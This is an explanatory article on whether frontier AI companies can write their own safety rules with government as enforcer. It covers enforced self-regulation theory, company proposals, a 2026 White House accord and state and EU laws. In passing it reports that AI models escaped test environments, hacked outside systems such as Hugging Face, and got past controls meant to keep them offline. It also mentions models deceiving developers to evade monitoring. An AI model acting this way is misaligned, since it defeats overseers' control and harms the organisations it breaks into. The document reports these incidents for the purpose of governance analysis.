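# Can AI companies write their own rules, with government as enforcer, while they compete?

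## What does it mean for companies to write the rules and government to enforce them?

In one model of AI governance, the companies that build the most capable AI systems write the safety rules, and a government checks compliance and punishes violations. Scholars of corporate crime developed the idea in the 1980s with coal mines and drug factories in mind, and it returned in 2026 as a serious proposal for AI in the United States. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Joint Commitment, a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, as a path towards a self-regulation standard. The difficulty is that these companies compete for customers, investment and technical lead, and a rule that slows one of them down helps the others.

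Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Many of these companies have already written their own rules in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after working on it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

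### Four jobs

Regulation involves four jobs: writing rules, monitoring whether companies follow them, judging whether a given act broke them, and punishing violations. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Somebody has to decide how much help is too much and which safeguards count, and somebody has to run the tests, or at least review the results. If the results are unclear and the company releases the model anyway, somebody has to decide whether it broke its promise and punish it if it did.

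One organisation can do all of this, but it need not. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, the standard work on the subject, point out that a government can hand over the writing of rules and keep the rest. (They count three functions, on the pattern of legislature, executive and court. It helps to separate judging from punishing, because an agency can find a breach and then do nothing.) The main arrangements differ in who does what:

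| Arrangement | Writes the rules | Monitors | Judges breaches | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Company or industry body | Company or industry body | Company or industry body | Company or industry body |
| Enforced self-regulation | Company, with government approval | Company's compliance staff, whom government audits | Company first, then government | Company first, then government |
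| Self-regulatory organisation | Private body, under government supervision | Private body | Private body, under government supervision | Private body, with government behind it |
| Direct government regulation | Government | Government inspectors | Agency or court | Agency or court |

A self-regulatory organisation is usually funded by its members' fees. AI proposals tend to copy an American example, FINRA, which oversees securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

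Real cases don't fit the table neatly. Even under direct government regulation, the industry may draft the rules. An official of the British drug manufacturers' association told the criminologist John Braithwaite that its own offices had produced many of the government's regulations. People also use "self-regulation" loosely for anything in the first three rows, which makes the public argument hard to follow. An essay in City Journal calls self-regulation the path most likely to produce sensible AI measures. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but denies that they could ever be all of it. The two positions are closer than they sound if "self-regulation" in the City Journal essay means the third row, but very far apart if it means the first.

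Few people who have gone through the details defend the first row. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four governance scenarios for controls on AI models that are already running, and ranks self-regulation without an independent certifier last. Of its twenty ratings for that scenario, three are "Blocks", the only three in the whole comparison, because the controls in question need a trusted outsider to vouch for them and a company cannot fill that role for itself. That reason is hard to dispute, although the ratings are researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

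### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite (1982) proposed the arrangement in the second row in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, and he and the legal scholar Ian Ayres expanded it in their book ten years later. The law requires each company to write a set of rules fitted to its own business. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment during this review. The company then sets up an internal compliance group, which inspects the business and recommends discipline for offenders. Government inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group, with occasional spot checks of the business itself. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. A company that breaks one of its own approved rules has broken the law.

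So the state enforces in two ways. It forces the company to regulate itself, and it can prosecute violations of the resulting rules. It also sets a minimum standard for the rules. In Braithwaite's example, a statute would allow the mine safety agency to approve only rules that would halve deaths and injuries in coal mines by a certain year.

Parts of this already existed when he wrote. American coal companies drew up their own plans for holding up mine roofs and controlling dust, and the agency needed only a couple of person-days each to approve most of them. Unusual plans could take up to thirty, and a regulator of frontier AI should probably expect nearly every plan to be unusual.

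Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish their model from what they call coregulation, in which an industry association negotiates common rules and the government oversees or ratifies them. Frontier AI has elements of both. A safety framework is one company's rulebook, while an accord among several companies seems closer to coregulation. When each company has its own rulebook, competitors don't have to agree on common rules, but each may suspect that a rival has got away with weaker ones.

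### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions for companies that break their rules. The agency starts with persuasion, which it uses most often. If that fails, it moves to a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence, and finally permanent revocation. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises through enforced self-regulation to detailed government command, first with discretion over punishment and then without it. An industry that abuses the trust it is given at one level can expect the government to move it up to the next.

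Both pyramids rest on an argument about motives. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, others obey only when it is in their interest, and the same manager often does both at different times. Calculating managers will exploit an agency that only persuades, but an agency that punishes every violation insults well-meaning managers, who then stop volunteering information and hire lawyers. The remedy is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it at once, and cooperates again as soon as the company does. The political scientist John Scholz had already applied this strategy to regulation, which he treated as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

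A regulator whose only penalty is closing a business can hardly ever use it. Taking a television station off the air over a minor offence is politically impossible, and the station knows this, so the threat is empty. A ladder of smaller penalties gives the agency a credible response to each size of offence. It also deals with stalling. A company can often save money by haggling over compliance for months, unless each month of haggling brings a heavier penalty.

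The severe penalties at the top are still necessary. If the worst possible penalty is a modest fine, a bold enough company can treat it as a cost of doing business. A severe sanction in reserve gives the company a reason to settle at the bottom, where settling puts little burden on either side, and the agency seldom has to carry out the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite call such an agency a "benign big gun".

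The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a study of ninety-six Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found a cluster of agencies that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. The book acknowledges that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. It also cites British water pollution inspectors who got results by bluffing, even though the fines available were tiny. This suggests that a company's belief in severe penalties may matter more than the penalties themselves. The enforcement pyramid's popularity is not a strong argument for it either. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential*, says it appealed to practitioners partly because it justified their professional autonomy.

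Tit-for-tat works because a company can cheat the regulator only once before it is punished. One breach is tolerable when the harm is a polluted river or a bad batch of pills. This limit of the strategy matters more for AI than for nursing homes. If the first serious breach could be a catastrophe, even one may be too many, and the agency would need to act before any harm occurs.

### Why let companies write the rules?

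The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that they know more than the government. Braithwaite compared company and government inspections at one Australian drug plant. The parent company sent three inspectors, unannounced, twice a year, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. Company inspectors could also do things that officials could not, such as slipping weak samples into the production line to see whether the laboratory noticed. AI is similar in that expertise in testing the most capable models is increasingly concentrated in private firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes.

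Speed is another reason to have companies write their own rules. An industry-wide rule has to suit every company, so officials keep redrafting it as objections come in, and the final version tends to lock in the methods that were current when they wrote it. A company can change its own rule as soon as the agency agrees, without setting a precedent for anyone else.

Tailored rules may even protect the public better than strict uniform ones. Braithwaite takes this point from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A company compares C, the cost of meeting a standard, with p × F, the probability that inspectors catch a breach multiplied by what the company then loses. It complies when C is smaller than p × F. Tightening the standard raises C and leaves p × F roughly where it was, so the companies that still comply do better while others give up and take their chances. Past some point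 the overall result gets worse. That point differs from company to company, which is a reason to ask more of those that can comply cheaply. (It is equally a reason to raise p and F.)

Government also lacks the staff to inspect everything, even at nuclear plants, where by one estimate American officials monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities each year. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's forerunner, inspected 45 per cent of its members, while in 1969 the SEC inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. These figures don't show how many violations the inspections caught. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable AI models or to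 judging developers' safeguards.

However, the staffing argument is weaker for AI than it looks. Securities regulators oversee a great many dealers, but only a few companies build frontier systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the law can therefore keep track of these companies without a massive increase in state capacity. This makes any kind of government monitoring easier, including direct regulation. The state lacks only a small number of very specialised people, whom it could in principle hire.

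### The basic objection

Companies profit from weak rules. Braithwaite wrote that companies may be better able than government to regulate their conduct, but "they are not necessarily more willing". Left alone, a company will stop violations that lose it money or cost nothing to stop, but it will commonly ignore advice that is more expensive to follow.

Government approval helps, but the company still writes the first draft. Its lawyers will spend longer on the text than any official can, and some of the loopholes they write into it will get through. Braithwaite conceded he had no satisfactory answer. His partial answer was that businesses evade every kind of rule, and that offenders usually escape by exploiting complexity, while a short rulebook for one company is less complex. He also thought only evidence could settle the matter.

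He was more confident about compliance staff. In some drug companies, only the president could overrule the head of quality control, and had to do so in writing. He thought no sensible president would take that risk for one batch. This argument is persuasive for drugs but less so for a frontier model, which may be the company's main product for the season, with a rival's release due the same month. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews work by the lawyer Jonas Schuett, who has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives AI companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

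*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the objection to AI companies' voluntary commitments and safety frameworks. The companies define what safety means, assess whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, and under these commitments no institution can compel them to change, delay or withdraw a release. This is a criticism of the first row of the table, where companies hold all four jobs. Enforced self-regulation is meant to answer it, but does so only for monitoring, judging and punishing. Companies would still be tempted to write weak rules, and the approving agency would have to know enough to spot them.

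### What the arrangement needs

Company-written rules protect the public only if a company that followed all of them would be reasonably safe. A legal minimum is supposed to ensure this, but one is hard to draft while, as the Council on Foreign Relations article observes, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Someone outside the company must also be able to see when it breaks the rules. As of July 2026, according to the same article, outside evaluators saw models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

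The expected penalty for a breach must also exceed what the company gains by it, and must be one the government would really impose. Finally, the rules must cover every developer. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warns that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. If a developer can stay out of the rules and release sooner, the companies that follow them are at a disadvantage and will not keep following them for long. Braithwaite's model addresses this by having the law require every company within its reach to write rules, whereas a voluntary accord does not bind a company that declines to sign.

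## What have AI companies and the White House agreed to so far?

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic published plans for governing frontier AI. Each plan gave the government more to do than the Joint Commitment, which six companies then signed at the White House on 29 September. Under that agreement, the companies do nearly everything themselves. They have since accepted deadlines, the first of which is 31 December 2026.

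### A standards body like FINRA

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. It would resemble FINRA, the self-regulatory body for securities brokers, and would also work under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate researchers and enough computing power to test models on a large scale. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download.

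The body would first decide which models count as frontier models. It would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), set thresholds on them and update both as AI improved. The scheme would cover any model that reached the thresholds, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

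A frontier developer would hand over each new model up to 30 days before release. The standards body would test how much the model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get around its safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would join tests related to national security. If a critical vulnerability turned up after release, the developer would work with the standards body to fix it.

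All of this would be voluntary at first. Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved effective, formalisation "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Few developers could easily accept losing that market, so exclusion would be a serious penalty. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready or which agency would keep a failing model off the market. Making the tests mandatory would presumably require an act of Congress, and the plan has no fallback if Congress never passes one.

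Hassabis deals more carefully with the danger that companies will shape the tests to suit themselves. At the start, the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later, as it learned the work, it would write them without the developers and keep them secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer those and little else.

The 30-day review leaves a gap, however. It covers finished models, and several of the incidents that caused alarm in 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still running tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. A review shortly before release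 comes too late for harm of this kind. (Hassabis does allow for tougher measures if the situation becomes serious enough, including a slowdown that the body would coordinate among developers.)

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted from government

OpenAI had published its own plan in June, the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed copying recent and pending state laws on frontier AI into federal law, then stopping the states from making their own. It also wanted to strengthen CAISI, the government office that tests frontier AI by agreement with developers, and make it the country's leading evaluator of these models. CAISI would measure, among other things, how far AI systems had begun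 to improve themselves.

So a government office would do much of the testing that Hassabis would give to an industry-funded body. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has things no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is a good argument, and it qualifies the usual case for company-written rules, that companies know more than the government. Companies do know more about their models, but officials know more about what a weapons programme needs, and testing whether a model could help with one requires both kinds of knowledge. OpenAI also has a clear interest in the other half of the plan, since one federal rulebook is cheaper to follow than a different one in each state.

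Press reports also described a Treasury-backed plan for a body under the SEC, and talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body. A body under the SEC would have an experienced agency overseeing it from the first day, although the SEC's expertise is in securities and it would have to learn about AI models from scratch. If the companies' body had no public authority behind it, it would have only the powers its members chose to give it, and no power over anyone else.

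The White House produced a looser agreement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and that the meeting ended with a new voluntary framework. The government did not publish it, and smaller AI companies were unhappy. Juan Londono, the Cato Institute analyst who later welcomed the Joint Commitment, was also unhappy, complaining that the White House seemed to have overlooked the basic question of what the testing was supposed to achieve (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*). Secrecy makes that problem worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following rules they have never read.

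On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thinks it makes sense now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet.

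Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

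Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would close the gap in Hassabis's plan because they would be present while a model was still in training. But they would judge a company largely against its own commitments, so they would be a weak check on a company that promises little.

All three plans would let an outsider examine the companies' work, but they require different things from the government. Hassabis needs it to supervise a private body and eventually to close the American market to models that fail. OpenAI wants a federal law and a federal tester. Amodei wants governments to require his rivals to do what Anthropic has already agreed to, and to help with forms of cooperation he calls legally challenging. A company has an obvious commercial interest in having the government hold its competitors to a standard it already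 meets, which is a reason to examine the standard closely, though not to refuse the request.

### The Joint Commitment, clause by clause

The accord of 29 September contains no standards body, no federal tester and no embedded evaluators. It consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while most press reports refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.)

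Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is best known for the chips other companies use to train their models. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, because Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models and rent computing power to other AI companies. No developer from outside the United States signed either.

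*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the accord's underlying principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four layers of controls and auditing follow from this principle.

The bottom layer consists of internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that they don't hack into technical systems or reach them in unintended ways. This goes further than Hassabis's review in that it covers training. But it doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, which a safety framework is supposed to do. Deutscher points out that the leading developers already have such controls and that these don't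 always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past a mechanism for keeping it off the web.

An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Braithwaite gave the compliance group in his model much the same task, but its director also had a legal duty to tell the government whenever managers overruled the group. The team in the accord answers to the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger. Another team would help only if the board were willing to side with it against management.

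The most substantial promise in the accord is to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's controls are working, because this brings in somebody from outside. The company hires the auditor, which raises doubts about independence, but the scope of the audit may matter just as much. Checking that the controls work is narrower than checking that the model is safe. If the controls look for only a few dangers, an auditor can truthfully report that they work well even if the model poses others.

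At the top, an independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. These directors have authority over managers, but they also have duties to the company and may weigh a costly delay differently than the public would.

The accord sensibly borrows its design from corporate finance. In a company listed on the American stock market, managers run controls over the accounts, internal auditors check those controls, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors supervises. The outside firm also works to detailed standards that the company did not write, and the SEC can punish the company for false accounts. The accord adopts the committees and audits, but not the common standards or the regulator.

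Under the accord, representatives of the companies will meet regularly to establish best practices for AI safety. This is the closest the accord comes to Hassabis's standards body. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits, mentioned by Deutscher, that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. The signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, but they set no date or condition for doing so.

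### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. A company that violates the accord therefore faces no fine under it and can presumably withdraw at any time. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no requirement to send the report to the government or publish it.

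A moral obligation has some force here, because six executives made their promises in public, alongside a president who can make life difficult for their businesses, and a proven breach would embarrass any of them. But that depends on people finding out. If only the boards see the audit reports, the public will probably learn of a breach through a leak or an accident, and the harm may already have happened.

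Trump added to the confusion when he told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could act when frontier models are not "used for the good". Those agencies might well catch a criminal who misuses a model, but they have no evident part in checking whether a developer's internal controls work. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Trump also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a familiar argument for self-regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with an accord in which an outside auditor has to do something very similar.

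Attendees disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said the same. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Vice President JD Vance took a similar line. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in his remarks that day he welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

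Londono considers the accord "in many ways a positive step", a much warmer verdict than he gave the August framework. There are good reasons for this view. The White House published this document, so anyone can hold the signatories to its wording. The White House also got five competing frontier developers to accept the same four measures on one day, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson had told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI. A statute would have taken much longer and might never have passed.

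His reservation is that the accord leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The question he asked in August is still open, because the companies have agreed to controls and to audits of them without saying what level of safety the controls should produce. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes much further and says the "only way" to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. "Only" is too strong, because voluntary controls reduce the risk if they catch even one dangerous model. But he is right that the accord does nothing about the race, since a signatory that delays a release because of a bad audit still falls behind one that doesn't delay.

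### The December deadlines

By 4 October Trump had announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton is a former chairman of the SEC, which fits a scheme that closely resembles financial auditing, though this may be a coincidence. Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

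The September accord had no dates. On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published a timetable on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SpaceX appears in the timetable in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

| What each company should have by then | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
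| An auditor from outside the company, hired but not necessarily at work | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Setting dates is an improvement because dated commitments are easier to check than a promise to set up "robust internal controls" at some point. From 1 January, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed a deadline it accepted in public.

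A company could meet every deadline in the commitments without changing how it trains or releases its models. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The auditor may also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. Each company sets its own standards, so the six companies may end up with six different minimums, and a company that expects a hard audit has a reason to set its minimum low. The companies need only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

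### Who does the four jobs?

In its mandatory stage, Hassabis's plan has somebody for nearly all four jobs of regulation, while the accord has clear gaps.

| Job | Hassabis's standards body, once mandatory | Joint Commitment, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Each company, with common best practices to come from the signatories' meetings |
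| Monitors | The standards body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | The company's internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Judges breaches | The standards body, which decides whether a model passes | The company's own board committee, and nobody outside the company |
| Punishes | Loss of the US market, though Hassabis names no agency to impose it | Nobody |

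The accord covers monitoring best, with two separate checks on the controls. It assigns nobody to punish violations, and it barely provides for judging them. A board committee can tell managers to fix a problem but cannot rule on a dispute between the company and anyone else. If Google's auditor passed a control that Anthropic's auditor would fail, neither company would have anywhere to take a complaint, and each would be left to suspect that the other had found a more lenient auditor.

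The Super Intelligence Force is the natural candidate for the unfilled roles. It has senior members and has already persuaded six rivals to accept the same dates. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the accord gives the task force only persuasion, the lowest step of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January, Clayton can complain to its chief executive, but the accord provides no penalty.

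## Which laws already hold AI companies to rules they wrote themselves?

A company that ignores the Joint Commitment faces no penalty under it, but California can already sue a large AI company that breaks its own published safety framework. New York will be able to do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar effect. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

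### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the full text, defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations include later fine-tuning and the revenue includes that of affiliates, so it is hard for a developer to avoid these duties by splitting up its training or its business.

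Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. In 2024, a company's promise to test its models wasn't legally binding, but a company that breaks the same promise today is breaking the law.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. All of this concerns catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision,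 or evading human control. A promise about fraud or children's safety would fall outside the required framework.

With each new model, the company publishes a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. About every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

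The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk and whether it follows its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban may cover more than its drafters intended. If a signatory of the Joint Commitment tells the public in January that its new safety controls are working and they aren't, California might have a case.

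Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A company that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company reluctant to report could dispute whether those conditions are met.

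The whistleblower rules are stronger. Employees who handle these risks can report a developer to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to fix the problem if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. The developer may not silence or punish them for doing so. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard for a civil case, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

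Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the framework and reporting rules. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the main duties. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue therefore faces no fine under this law for breaching those duties.

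### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, and postponed the start from 90 days after the Act became law to 1 January 2027. Its purpose was to bring the Act closer to California law, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. Long passages of the final text match California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue.

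New York's amendment, contained in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But New York's Act has no whistleblower chapter, and it rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the Act.

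New York also gives the job to a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office only collects a form and a fee, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The office's power to make rules could matter more. It may consider requiring further reports and publications where this would help safety, so it could ask for more than California does without new legislation.

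### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with further duties for providers of the most advanced models, which are classified under the Act as posing "systemic risk". These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. They are broad, and a separate Code of Practice explains in more detail how a company can meet them.

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. AI companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic risk. That chapter asks each signatory to write its own safety framework and share it with the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. So the companies write their own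 rules, but to a specification that outsiders wrote. This is closer to Braithwaite's original model, which includes a legal minimum, than anything in the American state laws.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company's willingness to sign one set of commitments is evidently a poor guide to whether it will sign another, since Meta and xAI signed the White House accord and Amazon and Microsoft did not.

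A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Act requires of it. Signing appeals to companies because they then know in advance what the Commission will accept. Bertuzzi also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

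The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and recall them from the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also impose fines. Neither state has the power to demand access to models. California's law relies on documents the company prepares and gives officials no right to test a model.

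### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model could help with biological weapons. In March 2027, with a rival about to launch, the developer skips the test and releases its model, and nobody is harmed.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the breach? | Failing to comply with its own framework | The same | Failing to assess systemic risk as the AI Act requires |
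| Who might find out? | Safety staff, or a reader who compares the framework with the transparency report | The same, and possibly the new state office | The AI Office, if it asks for records or access to the model |
| What could follow? | A lawsuit by the Attorney General and up to $1 million | The same, with up to $3 million for a repeat | Demands for information, a fine or a recall |

In California, a developer that skips a test required by its own framework breaks the law even if no harm follows. Good faith does not excuse the skipped test, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. If the developer claims in its transparency report that it ran the test, it commits a second violation. If it leaves the test out, anyone who carefully compares the report with the framework can see the gap. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the developer need not report it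 to the state.
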